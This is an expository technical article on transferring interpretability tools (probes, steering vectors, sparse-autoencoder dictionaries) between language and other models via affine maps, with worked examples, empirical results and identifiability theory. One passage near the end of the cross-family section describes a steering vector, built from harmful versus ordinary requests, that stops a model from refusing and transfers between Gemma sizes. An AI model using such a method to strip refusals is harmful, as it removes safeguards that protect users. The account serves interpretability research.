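# Transferring Probes, Steering Vectors and Dictionaries Between Models Trained on Different Kinds of Data

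## What is carried between models, and what "different data" can mean

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, a photograph or the structure of a molecule, into an output through a series of layers. After each layer, the network's internal state is a list of numbers called an activation, and the length of the list is the layer's width. Each activation can be treated as a point in the layer's activation space, which has one dimension per number in the list. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, researchers usually look at the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. They often use its value at the last token (word or word-piece) of a text to represent the whole text.

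Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers encode. They often assume that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space, and they find these directions using labelled examples. Such labels are plentiful for text but usually scarce for molecules, proteins and physical simulations. If a tool built from text still worked inside a model trained on non-human data, people could interpret that model in familiar terms, which matters to anyone who has to audit it.

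### Three tools

A probe is a direction *w* whose inner product with an activation *h*, written *w·h*, scores whether a concept is present. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a truthfulness probe for each of three language models. They ran true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, through each model and computed a direction that separates the two groups of activations. On held-out answers, a random true answer outscored a random false one about 96% of the time. The direction still may not represent truth, since true and false statements can also differ in their wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares Marks and Tegmark's truth probes with a decoder that uses only the words and short word sequences in each statement. Wording can account for a probe's performance up to the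 decoder's level, so only the margin above that needs another explanation.

A steering vector is a vector added to a model's activations to change its behavior. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, made one that changes the language of a model's replies. Using 100 pairs of sentences in English and a second language, they subtracted the mean activation on the English tokens from the mean on the second language's tokens. They then set the activations' component along this direction to its typical value for the second language. The model began to answer in that language without being instructed to.

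A probe and a steering vector are both directions, so people often use one as the other. Sadeghi and Becker found that different directions work best for probing and steering. For truthfulness, when side effects on unrelated text were equal, steering with the best probe shifted the model's preference between true and false answers only 21% to 64% as far as steering with the difference of class means.

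A dictionary is a large set of feature directions into which activations are decomposed. The usual way to learn one is a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that approximates each activation as

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

where the *d*'s are the feature directions, *b* is a fixed offset and the *f*'s are non-negative strengths, nearly all of them zero for any one input. The number of features *m* is much larger than the width of the layer. Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a sentence about buying apples, bananas and pears. One feature might be active on the last comma of a list and another on words for food. If the sentence instead concerns somebody who fosters cats, dogs and fish, the comma feature stays active and the food feature drops out.

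### Why a direction means nothing in another network

Suppose three tiny networks each store two facts about a picture, the shape in it and the colour, in an activation of two numbers.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Red circle | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Blue square | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−3, −1) |

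In network A, the probe (1, 0) detects shape, with a score of 1 for squares and −1 for circles. Network B holds the same four points after a quarter turn, which leaves the distances and angles between them unchanged. The probe (1, 0) now gives −1 for both red pictures and 1 for both blue ones, so it detects colour, and the probe for shape is (0, 1). Network C holds A's points stretched and slanted. There (1, 0) again sorts the pictures by colour, and the right probe for shape is (1, −2). But the steering vector that turns a circle into a square is (2, 0) in both A and C. A probe and a steering vector for the same concept can therefore need different corrections when moved to a new network, unless the networks differ only by a rotation, which turns both in the same way.

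Nothing about the networks' outputs need reveal the difference. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, point out that one can multiply a layer's activations by any invertible matrix, build the inverse matrix into the layers that follow, and leave the network's function exactly as it was. (The normalisation steps inside most current models narrow this freedom, but they still allow every rotation.)

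Networks end up with different coordinates even when their training differs only by chance. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022), Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues trained a small network on images of handwritten digits several times from scratch. The network encoded each image as just two numbers, so they could plot the results directly. The distances between digits were about the same in every run, but the positions differed. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that in larger spaces, too, the main axes of one training run do not line up with those of other runs, though each run shows a similar shape when plotted along its own axes. Moschella and colleagues also compared two standard sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, over about 20,000 shared English words. The cosine between a word's two vectors averaged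 0.01, so on average they were nearly at right angles.

Vectors from two models often cannot be compared directly, because the models' activations differ in width and an inner product requires vectors with the same number of entries. For example, *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) paired Llama 3 70B, which has 8,192 numbers per activation, with models as small as Llama 3.2 1B, which has 2,048.

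A poor match in raw coordinates is therefore weak evidence that two networks hold different information. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026), Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, came last when the models' activations were compared by nearest neighbours without a fitted map. But the best of the 20 linear maps between models was between Mamba and a transformer. After mapping, 97% of held-out inputs were closest to their own counterpart, compared with 3% expected by chance. The samples were small, with only 128 inputs for fitting each map, so the exact ranking of pairs may not be reliable.

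### Retention

To carry a tool, then, one first needs a map from the activation space of the source model, where somebody built the tool, to that of the target model. In most of the work on transfer this is an affine map, a matrix plus an offset, fitted to pairs of activations. How well the tool survives the trip is measurable against a native tool, meaning one built directly in the target:

retention = (carried tool − baseline) / (native tool − baseline)

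All three quantities measure performance on the same test inputs. The baseline is chance for a probe and the unsteered target model's performance for a steering vector. For example, if a native probe ranks a true answer above a false one 96% of the time and the carried probe does so 89% of the time, they beat chance by 46 and 39 points, so retention is 39/46, or about 85%. Sadeghi and Becker report retention of 81% to 91% for truthfulness and sentiment probes carried between their three models. Steering vectors retained 44% to 93% of the native effect.

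The ratio has weaknesses. When the native probe is close to perfect, a real loss of separation between the classes lowers the ranking score only slightly. Sadeghi and Becker's carried probes kept 65% to 79% on a scale that measures the separation itself. When the native tool barely beats the baseline, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes unstable. Retention can also exceed 100%, or fall below zero if the carried tool does worse than the baseline.

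### Three kinds of data

A claim that a tool works "across domains" can refer to the training data each model learned from, the fitting data used to fit the map between models, or the test data the transferred tool is used on. Any one of these can change while the others stay the same.

FastText and Word2Vec were trained on different collections of text, but they share a vocabulary, so the same English words can be used both to relate the two spaces and to test the result. When Moschella and colleagues described each word by its similarity to 300 shared reference words instead of by its raw vector, the average cosine between the two models' descriptions of a word rose from 0.01 to 0.86. The difference in training data did little harm here, presumably because both collections were samples of one language.

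The text used to fit the maps between models can by itself determine whether a transfer works. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, transferred the same tools between the same 11 language models, in all 110 ordered pairs, and varied only this text. One of the tools was a direction that picks the correct answer out of four. With maps fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions, it recovered 77% of the improvement that the target model's own direction brings on TruthfulQA. Adding unlabelled questions with candidate answers, the kind of text the direction is meant to score, raised this to 98%. With maps fitted only on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, the figure was 15%. A sentiment probe, for which guessing gives 50% accuracy, reached 82% with ordinary questions, 90% once unlabelled reviews were added, and 58% with arithmetic alone. Somebody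 who had tried only the arithmetic maps could easily have concluded that the models represent sentiment in unrelated ways.

A tool can fail on new data even when the model stays the same. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a correctness probe built from TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, another collection of right and wrong answers, where 0.5 is chance. The same kind of probe refitted on HaluEval reached 0.99. Correctness was readable on both datasets, but along nearly perpendicular directions. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) works out the geometry for shapes and colours much like those in the table above. A shape probe built from red objects works on blue ones to the extent that the shape directions for the two colours align. If the cosine between them is 1, the probe transfers fully. At 0 it is useless, and below 0 it points the wrong way.

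It is useful to compare a tool carried over from another model with one built on the target model itself, using the same inputs. If both tools come from the same labelled examples and both fail, the examples are probably at fault rather than the transfer.

### Degrees of separation

The possible sources of pairs for fitting a map between two models depend on what the models have in common. The cases range from having pairs with no extra work to having none.

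| Degree of separation | The two models | Source of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | Language models trained on one corpus | Any text |
| Overlapping text, another subject | Language models with overlapping corpora | Text on one subject, while the tool is used on another |
| Images and text joined by shared labels | An image classifier and a language model | Names of the image categories |
| Scientific data joined to text by human descriptions | A model of molecules, for example, and a language model | Written descriptions of the molecules |
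| No shared inputs, labels or descriptions | A model of physical simulations, for example, and a language model | None |

Chen and colleagues studied pairs of models, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same family. Both models in a pair were trained on the same data, so the obvious differences between them are size and width.

When two models were trained on overlapping text but a map between them is fitted on one subject and tested on another, the data differ more between fitting and testing than between the models. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong and colleagues scored such maps by R², which is 1 when a map predicts the target model's activations perfectly and 0 when it does no better than predicting their average. Maps fitted and tested on the same collection scored about 0.50 on TruthfulQA and 0.40 on GSM8K. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA and tested on GSM8K averaged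 −3.83, and those fitted on GSM8K and tested on TruthfulQA averaged −1.73, both far worse than predicting the average every time.

Labels can link models that share no kind of input. Murphy and Brostow used 19 image classifiers trained on photographs and 1,000 numbered categories, without any text. But people had named the categories, and each name pairs a category in the classifier with a word in a language model. Murphy and Brostow fitted maps on just under 600 names and tested them on 120 others. Vectors carried from language models into classifiers had 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vectors, and those carried the other way had 20%. The classifiers' training still depended on people, who chose the categories and sorted the photographs into them.

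A network trained on molecules may have had no such labels. Connecting it to a language model requires bridge data, which is fitting data that pairs items of two different kinds, here a molecule and a written description of it. The language model processes the description, the scientific model processes the molecule, and the map learns to connect the two activations. What the writers of the descriptions knew or cared about can therefore influence the map.

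At the last degree this procedure cannot be used, because a supervised map is fitted by minimizing the total error over a set of pairs, and there are no pairs. Some methods do not need them. Murphy and Brostow cite work by Conneau and colleagues that aligned the word vectors of two languages without a bilingual dictionary. But aligning two spaces with no known correspondences relies on the points being arranged similarly in both. That is plausible for two human languages, whose speakers talk about much the same things. Whether it is true of a language model and a model of turbulent flow is the question at issue, and there would be no known pairs against which to check the answer. Retention may also be impossible to measure, because its denominator requires a native probe, which nobody can build if nobody can say which flows express the concept.

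## Two language models trained on the same text

Any sentence can link two language models trained on the same corpus, because running it through both produces a pair of activations. Transfer should be easiest here, so these results are a baseline for comparison with models that have less in common.

### Fitting the map

The first step is to choose a layer in each model. Chen and colleagues studied pairs of models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They fixed a layer in the smaller model and matched it with the layer in the larger one that had the highest SVCCA score, which measures how strongly the main directions of variation in two sets of activations correlate. Layer 6 of GPT-2 small, for example, was matched with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium. Sadeghi and Becker instead took the layer about 44% of the way through each model. When they later tried ten depths, no other layer improved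 average probing performance by more than 0.004 on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1.

Both models then process the same text. Models from one family usually split text into the same tokens, so their activations can be paired token by token. Chen and colleagues did this on 180,000 samples from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Models from different families split words differently, so Sadeghi and Becker used one activation per text and cut 8,000 Wikipedia sentences at word boundaries so that the last token always fell on the same word. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, matched tokens by character position, pairing each token of one model with the first token of the other that ends at the same character or later.

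Write *x* for the source model's activation on some input and *y* for the target model's activation on the same input. The affine map predicts

*y* ≈ *Mx* + *p*

where *M* is a matrix and *p* the offset. Ridge regression chooses them to minimize

Σ ‖*yᵢ* − *Mxᵢ* − *p*‖² + α‖*M*‖²

The sum is the squared prediction error over all pairs, and ‖*M*‖² is the sum of the squared entries of *M*. The penalty matters because *M* is large. With Llama 3.1 8B as the source, each predicted number has its own 4,096 coefficients, which Sadeghi and Becker estimated from 12,800 texts. Without a penalty, many coefficients would fit chance patterns in the sample. They chose the constant α by checking predictions on 3,200 other texts. None of these texts had labels for truth or sentiment, the concepts they wanted to transfer.

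Transferring a probe also requires a reverse map, *x* ≈ *Ny* + *q*. If the models differ in width, *M* is not square and so has no inverse. Even at equal widths, two separate regressions do not undo each other, because each one shrinks whatever it cannot predict perfectly. If two standardized quantities correlate at 0.8, the best prediction multiplies by 0.8 in either direction, so a round trip returns only 64% of the original value. Sadeghi and Becker accepted this and fitted the two maps separately. Chen and colleagues trained them together to minimize the sum of four errors, two from the maps' predictions and two from round trips starting at each model. The round-trip terms push the maps toward inverting each other, and including them improved the results.

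Two models that share a vocabulary also provide pairs of vectors without any text, because each model has an unembedding vector for every token. A model compares this vector with its final activation to score the token as the next one. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, used least squares to fit a matrix that maps one model's unembedding vectors to the other's. They then used the matrix to transfer steering vectors between the models' hidden layers, within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families.

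### Separate rules for steering vectors and probes

A steering vector *v* moves the source activation from *x* to *x* + *v*. The predicted target activation then moves by

(*M*(*x* + *v*) + *p*) − (*Mx* + *p*) = *Mv*

The offset cancels, so a steering vector goes forward through the matrix alone.

A probe *w* turns an activation into a score. Inside the target model there is only *y* to score, so one has to write the source activation in terms of *y* using the reverse map:

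*w·x* ≈ *w·*(*Ny* + *q*) = (*Nᵀw*)*·y* + *w·q*

The carried probe is *Nᵀw*, where *Nᵀ* is the transpose of *N* (*N* with its rows and columns exchanged). The constant *w·q* adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change the ranking of inputs, but anyone using a fixed cut-off has to shift the cut-off by that amount.

In a small example using the shapes and colours from the previous section, the source is network A and the target is network C with every activation shifted by (4, 2).

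| Input | Source activation | Target activation |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (7, 3) |
| Red circle | (−1, 1) | (5, 3) |
| Blue square | (1, −1) | (3, 1) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |

The map that fits these pairs exactly is *y*₁ = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 4 and *y*₂ = *x*₂ + 2. So *M* has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the offset *p* is (4, 2). Solving for *x* gives *x*₁ = *y*₁ − 2*y*₂ and *x*₂ = *y*₂ − 2, so *N* has rows (1, −2) and (0, 1).

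In the source, adding (2, 0) turns a circle into a square. Multiplying this vector by *M* leaves it unchanged, and adding it in the target moves the blue circle at (1, 1) to the blue square at (3, 1). The source's shape probe is (1, 0). Carrying it to the target gives *Nᵀ*(1, 0) = (1, −2), which scores both squares 1 and both circles −1. Multiplying the probe by *M* instead would leave it at (1, 0), which scores the red square 7, the red circle 5, the blue square 3 and the blue circle 1. The probe would then rank the target activations by colour, with the red circle above the blue square.

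The same mistake also makes transfer much worse in real models. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes into Gemma 3 12B with the steering rule, retention was between −10% and 17%, compared with 86% to 91% with the probe rule. Steering vectors transferred out of Gemma with the probe rule had almost no effect or a slightly negative one, while those transferred with the steering rule had 62% to 81% of the native effect.

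Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, use a different formula for steering. They hypothesize that an affine map connects the activations of any two models that share a tokenizer and training data, given suitable layers. They transfer a steering vector *v* as *Mv* + *p*, including the offset *p* as if the vector were an activation. In the example above, the circle-to-square vector would become (2, 0) + (4, 2) = (6, 2). Added to the blue circle at (1, 1), it gives (7, 3), the red square, so it changes the colour as well as the shape. The vector for the opposite change, (−2, 0), would become (2, 2), which also adds red, turning a blue square into a red circle.

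The offset thus adds the same displacement to every carried vector. It also makes the carried direction depend on the length of *v*, since the offset changes the direction less when *v* is longer. How much this matters depends on the length of *p* relative to *Mv*. Bello and colleagues report successful steering, so the offset cannot have been large enough to mask the concept in their experiments. But there is no reason to include it, and Chen and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Sadeghi and Becker leave it out.

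### Rewriting a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has a detector for each feature as well as a feature direction. The detector *eᵢ* works like a probe, with its own constant *aᵢ*:

*fᵢ* = σ(*eᵢ·x* + *aᵢ*)

The function σ sets most strengths to zero, for instance by keeping only the largest few. As before, the *dᵢ* are the feature directions and *b* is the fixed offset.

Chen and colleagues noticed that a dictionary can be used in the target by mapping each target activation back to the source, running the autoencoder there, and mapping its output forward again. Since both maps are affine, the three steps collapse into one new autoencoder. Its strengths are

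*fᵢ* = σ((*Nᵀeᵢ*)*·y* + *eᵢ·q* + *aᵢ*)

and its reconstruction of the target activation is

*y* ≈ (*Mb* + *p*) + *f*₁*Md*₁ + … + *fₘMdₘ*

Every detector follows the probe rule and every feature direction follows the steering rule. The offsets of the two maps only change the constants.

In the example, suppose the source dictionary has one feature for squares, whose detector and direction are both (1, 0), and one for red, whose detector and direction are both (0, 1). The carried detectors are (1, −2) for squares and (0, 1) for red, and the carried directions are (1, 0) and (2, 1). For the red square at (7, 3), the square detector gives 7 − 6 = 1 and the red detector gives 3 − 2 = 1, where the subtracted 2 comes from the offset of the reverse map. The reconstruction, (4, 2) + (1, 0) + (2, 1) = (7, 3), is exact.

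If the target had a third number that records whether the picture is large or small, and the source recorded nothing about size, the carried dictionary could not detect or rebuild size, because its directions would still span only a plane. In general, every new feature direction has the form *Mdᵢ*, and *M* has only as many columns as the source activation has numbers. The rank of the carried dictionary (the number of independent directions in it) therefore cannot exceed the smaller model's width. For Gemma 2, that limit is 2,304 directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Learning more features in the smaller model would not help, since *M* would map them into the same 2,304 dimensions.

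### From small models to large ones in the same family

Before transferring any tools, Chen and colleagues tested their maps by stitching the two models together. They ran a text through the early layers of one model, mapped the activations, and ran the other model's later layers on the result. The table gives the next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Family, with smaller and larger model | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Small early layers, large late layers | Large early layers, small late layers |
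|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model in each pair limits the hybrid's performance. This fits the hybrid in which GPT-2 small feeds GPT-2 medium, which performs almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small. But the other five hybrids are clearly worse than either of the models they combine, so the map must also lose or distort something the later layers need. Their losses are still far lower than scrambled activations would produce, even though the map is only a single matrix and offset.

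Dictionaries transferred less well. The original Gemma dictionary left 21% of the variance in the 2B model's activations unexplained, and 42% in the 9B model's after transfer. The unexplained share rose from 11% to 39% for GPT-2 and from 17% to 52% for Pythia. These figures do not measure retention, because they compare the transferred dictionary with the original in the smaller model rather than with one trained on the larger model.

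The rank limit can explain only part of the increase in loss. Mapping GPT-2 medium's activations to the small model's space and back raises its loss by just 0.04. Replacing GPT-2 small's activations with its own dictionary's reconstructions raises the loss by 0.08. Yet using the transferred dictionary, which combines the two steps, raises GPT-2 medium's loss by 0.96. The errors evidently compound, perhaps because the dictionary was trained on the small model's real activations and now receives approximations of them. In Gemma, the same two steps raise the loss by 0.30 and 0.50 separately and by 0.85 together, which is close to their sum.

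A carried dictionary is still a useful starting point for further training. Chen and colleagues trained dictionaries for Pythia 160M, starting some from random values and others from the dictionary of Pythia 70M. The runs that started from the carried dictionary needed 30% to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance, even after counting the computation for the map, which is about 1% of a full training run. These figures exclude the computation for training the 70M dictionary, which they estimate at about two thirds of that for a full 160M run, so the method saves computation only for someone who already has the smaller dictionary or wants both. The advantage may also shrink in longer runs, because the curves they fitted to loss against computation fall slightly faster when training starts from random values, although they call the fits approximate.

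Some features transferred better than others. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences to change the topic but keep the structure. They classed features that remained active through all the rewrites as structural and the rest as semantic. They then tested whether each feature contributed to next-token predictions in the same way before and after the transfer from GPT-2 small to medium. Structural features mostly did, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings while handling the basic structure of language in much the same way. The sorting is noisy because it depends on how well the rewrites preserved structure.

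Probes gave better results. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia 70M's activations and applied to Pythia 160M through the reverse map was about as accurate as one trained on Pythia 160M itself. Probes built from a few dictionary features also beat chance on most tasks without retraining, but they struggled to identify programming languages and human languages. Retraining them on the same transferred features largely fixed this, because the features were still informative for those tasks and only the probes' original weights had stopped working.

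### Steering that depends on the language

Language was also the test for steering. Chen and colleagues carried their vectors for reply language between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and counted how often the model answered 163 English prompts in the intended language. Without steering it did so at most 1% of the time. They tried 20 languages, of which these seven show the range:

| Language | 9B, native vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, native vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
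|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% | 69% | 60% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |

The German vector keeps almost all of its effect when transferred in either direction, while the Czech vector keeps almost none. Over all 20 languages, native vectors in the 9B model succeed 32% of the time and transferred ones 22%, but almost no individual language is close to these averages. For French and Italian, the transferred vector works far better in the 9B model than the native one, which barely works. Chen and colleagues cap the ratio of transferred to native performance at 1 in their summary, so these two languages look like perfect transfers and readers can't see how weak the native vectors are.

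Greek is the most informative failure. Native vectors produce Greek about 85% of the time in both models, so each model has a direction that works, but the map from 2B to 9B does not take one to the other. Chen and colleagues found that transfer works better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText, the text they used to fit the map. The map may be less accurate for languages that were rare in that text. But languages that are rare on the web were probably also rare in the models' training data, so the two models may represent them less similarly. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

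Chen and colleagues took only the direction of each transferred vector from the source model. After mapping the vector, they set its strength from the target model's activations on text in the desired language. The method therefore still needs to run example text through the target model, though not to find the direction.

Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues computed these vectors on the last token of a chat prompt, next to markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Such markers do not occur in ordinary web pages, so the map was not fitted on them. The researchers suspect this is why the results were weak.

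Bello and colleagues had more success with refusal on the same family of models. They subtracted the mean activation on harmful requests from the mean on ordinary instructions, and used the difference to stop a model from refusing. Vectors transferred between the 2B and 9B models, in either direction, had the same effect as the receiving model's own vector. The evidence is fairly thin, with 15 responses at each steering strength and GPT-4.1 as the judge. They also ran a broader set of multiple-choice tests, such as whether the model would prefer to work in secret. On most of these, the 9B model's own vector and the one transferred from the 2B model shifted its answers in closely correlated ways. But they note that a concurrent study by Oozeer and colleagues found mixed or negative results for affine maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear one.

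### Models from different families

Two sizes of Gemma may resemble each other because the same company built them in the same way. Sadeghi and Becker instead used models from three companies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The models' training texts presumably overlap a great deal, but nobody outside the companies can check how much. Sadeghi and Becker tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, on each of the six ordered pairs of models, for a total of 12 comparisons.

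Probe retention (81% to 91%) was higher than steering retention in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to call retention of 80% or more strong and anything below 50% weak. By that standard, probe transfer was strong and steering transfer weak in one comparison, and both were strong in two. The remaining nine were inconclusive, mostly because steering retention fell between the two thresholds.

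The count of 11 out of 12 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Each model takes part in eight of the comparisons, so one unusual model can affect most of the results. Probes also transfer better than vectors in nine comparisons instead of 11 when the measure is the separation between classes, which is fairer when native probes are nearly perfect. On a third concept, whether a model can answer a given factual question, native probes are further from perfect and the gap between probes and vectors is wider. Carried probes kept 89% to 96% of above-chance performance, while carried vectors had 30% to 79% of the native effect on how often the model answers that it does not know.

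Some of the difference may come from the map and not from the models. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target model's activations on held-out Wikipedia sentences, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Probes can still work with such poor predictions because a probe needs the map to get only one number right per input, and the other few thousand can be wrong. With a steering vector, the whole displacement matters, so any part that the map loses or misdirects reduces the vector's effect or disturbs something else.

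However, a transferred vector does not have to resemble the target model's own vector to work. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen into Gemma, their cosine similarities with Gemma's own vector were only −0.17 and −0.02. The transferred vectors still had about 70% of its effect, so comparing angles alone would have wrongly suggested that the transfer had failed. Gemma's own vector seems to consist largely of components that have little to do with sentiment, and the transferred vectors lacked these components.

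Gorbett and Jana are more sceptical about how deep the similarity goes. They mapped the final activations of one model into the space of another, then used the second model's output layer to turn them into words. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 7B answered 70% correctly by itself and 68% through the output layer of Gemma 3 270M, which scores 22% on its own. Gemma scored 21% through Qwen's output layer. As with Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 hybrid, the model that supplies the activations limits performance. In tests of free text generation over 34 pairs, quality had a correlation of 0.90 with how often the two models split text into the same tokens.

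When Gorbett and Jana repeated the alignment layer by layer, it failed almost entirely in the early and middle layers and worked only in the last one or two. They conclude that independently trained models share the geometry of their outputs but not the computation that produces them. Similarity in the final layers is the least surprising kind, because activations there have to encode the next word, and two competent models will mostly agree on that. Sadeghi and Becker's probes nevertheless transferred between model families at 44% of the depth. Both findings can be right, because generating fluent text requires the map to preserve most of an activation, while a truthfulness probe requires it to preserve only a single direction.

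## Why a simple map can exist, and what shared data has to do with it

Many of the transfers between language models succeeded with only a matrix and an offset. This is surprising because two neural networks could in principle arrange the same information so differently that no matrix and offset would map one arrangement onto the other. Identifiability theory, which studies how much of a model's internals can be determined from its outputs alone, partly explains why such simple maps work.

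### Equal predictions force a linear map

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that score each possible output with an inner product. Write *f*(*x*) for a model's final activation on input *x*, and *g*(*y*) for the vector that belongs to output *y*. In a language model, *g*(*y*) is the unembedding vector of token *y*. The model's probabilities are

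*p*(*y*|*x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y′*))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs *y′*. GPT-2, GPT-3 and most image classifiers have this form.

Suppose a second model, with *f′* and *g′*, gives exactly the same probabilities on every input. For any two tokens *a* and *b*, dividing *p*(*a*|*x*) by *p*(*b*|*x*) cancels the sum, and taking logarithms leaves

*f*(*x*)·(*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*)) = *f′*(*x*)·(*g′*(*a*) − *g′*(*b*))

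If the activations have *D* numbers, choose *D* pairs of tokens and put the differences between their vectors into the columns of two matrices, *L* for the first model and *L′* for the second. The *D* equations then read

*Lᵀf*(*x*) = *L′ᵀf′*(*x*)

and if both matrices have inverses, *f′*(*x*) equals (*L′ᵀ*)⁻¹*Lᵀ* times *f*(*x*). This matrix does not depend on *x*, so it relates the two models on every input.

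The output vectors change in a complementary way, following the same rule as probes, because both produce a score by taking a dot product with the activations. Suppose network A from the example with shapes and colours scores the word "square" with the output vector (1, 0). Network C can give the word the same scores only if its output vector is (1, −2). Carrying the shape probe (1, 0) from A to C gives the same vector.

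The proof needs *D* linearly independent differences, a requirement that Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. A model must therefore have at least *D* + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand numbers per activation, but a classifier with 10 categories and 512 numbers in its final activation does not. The two models must also have the same width, and the theorem covers only the final activation.

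*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the conditions on width and diversity and reaches a weaker conclusion. Any part of an activation that never affects an inner product with an output vector can vary without changing the model's predictions. If the output vectors all lie in a plane, for example, the component of the activation perpendicular to that plane can be any function of the input. Two models with equal predictions then have a linear relation only after one removes these parts. A probe that relies on such a part may have no counterpart in the other model.

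Real models fit the theory fairly well. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and found much stronger linear correlations between the models' last layers than between three earlier layers. In small image models, the similarity grew with training data and the number of hidden units. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) compares pairs of pre-trained models that share an architecture and a dataset, and finds that a linear map aligns GPT-type models very well. A rotation with a change of scale is enough to align masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image.

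The theory also fits Gorbett and Jana's success in the last layers, but it does not explain why Sadeghi and Becker's probes transferred from much earlier ones. Identifiability for intermediate layers is still an open problem.

### Which condition fails when the data differ

The proof's first assumption is that the two models make the same predictions, whatever data they were trained on. When two models do, the usual reason is that they share training data. With enough text and capacity, training pushes a language model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its corpus, so two models trained on the same corpus approach the same probabilities. A model trained on medical notes and one trained on novels will continue "the patient" differently, so they don't satisfy the assumption.

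| Condition | Same corpus, same tokens | Different corpora and tokens | Language model and molecular model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models accept the same inputs | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| They choose among the same outputs | Yes | Only in part | No |
| They give the same probabilities | Nearly | Less closely | No basis for comparison |

Sadeghi and Becker's three models belong in the middle column. They also don't all have the same width, so their results are evidence that transfer can work even where Roeder and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee it.

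Even two models trained on the same corpus give only nearly equal probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that this closeness does not guarantee similar representations. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(*p*/*p′*) over outputs drawn from the first model. Ordinary training on a corpus minimizes the same quantity, up to a constant.

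The counterexample gives every label an output vector of the same length and places each input's activation nearest to its label's vector. The second model is built the same way, but with the vectors reassigned among the labels. Both models still favour the same label on every input, and lengthening the output vectors makes both almost certain of that label. At a length of 18, the divergence between the models was 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two sets of activations and near 0 when they are linearly unrelated, stayed at about 0.001.

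This is possible because the KL divergence gives very little weight to improbable outputs, while the proof of the theorem uses all of them. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, the logarithms differ by 6.9, but the token adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence.

Nielsen and colleagues saw similar swaps in photograph classifiers whose activations had only two numbers each. In one training run trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another between cars and horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), and the canonical correlation between their activations was 0.55. But their predictions were not close, with a divergence above 1.1, so this case shows only that equal performance does not imply similar activations. In tests on artificial data, wider networks were more alike.

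A stricter measure of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the logits, which are the scores *f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*) before they become probabilities. Let *δ*² be the squared difference between the two models' centred logits, summed over outputs and averaged over inputs. Then

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − *δ*²/(*Dμ*)

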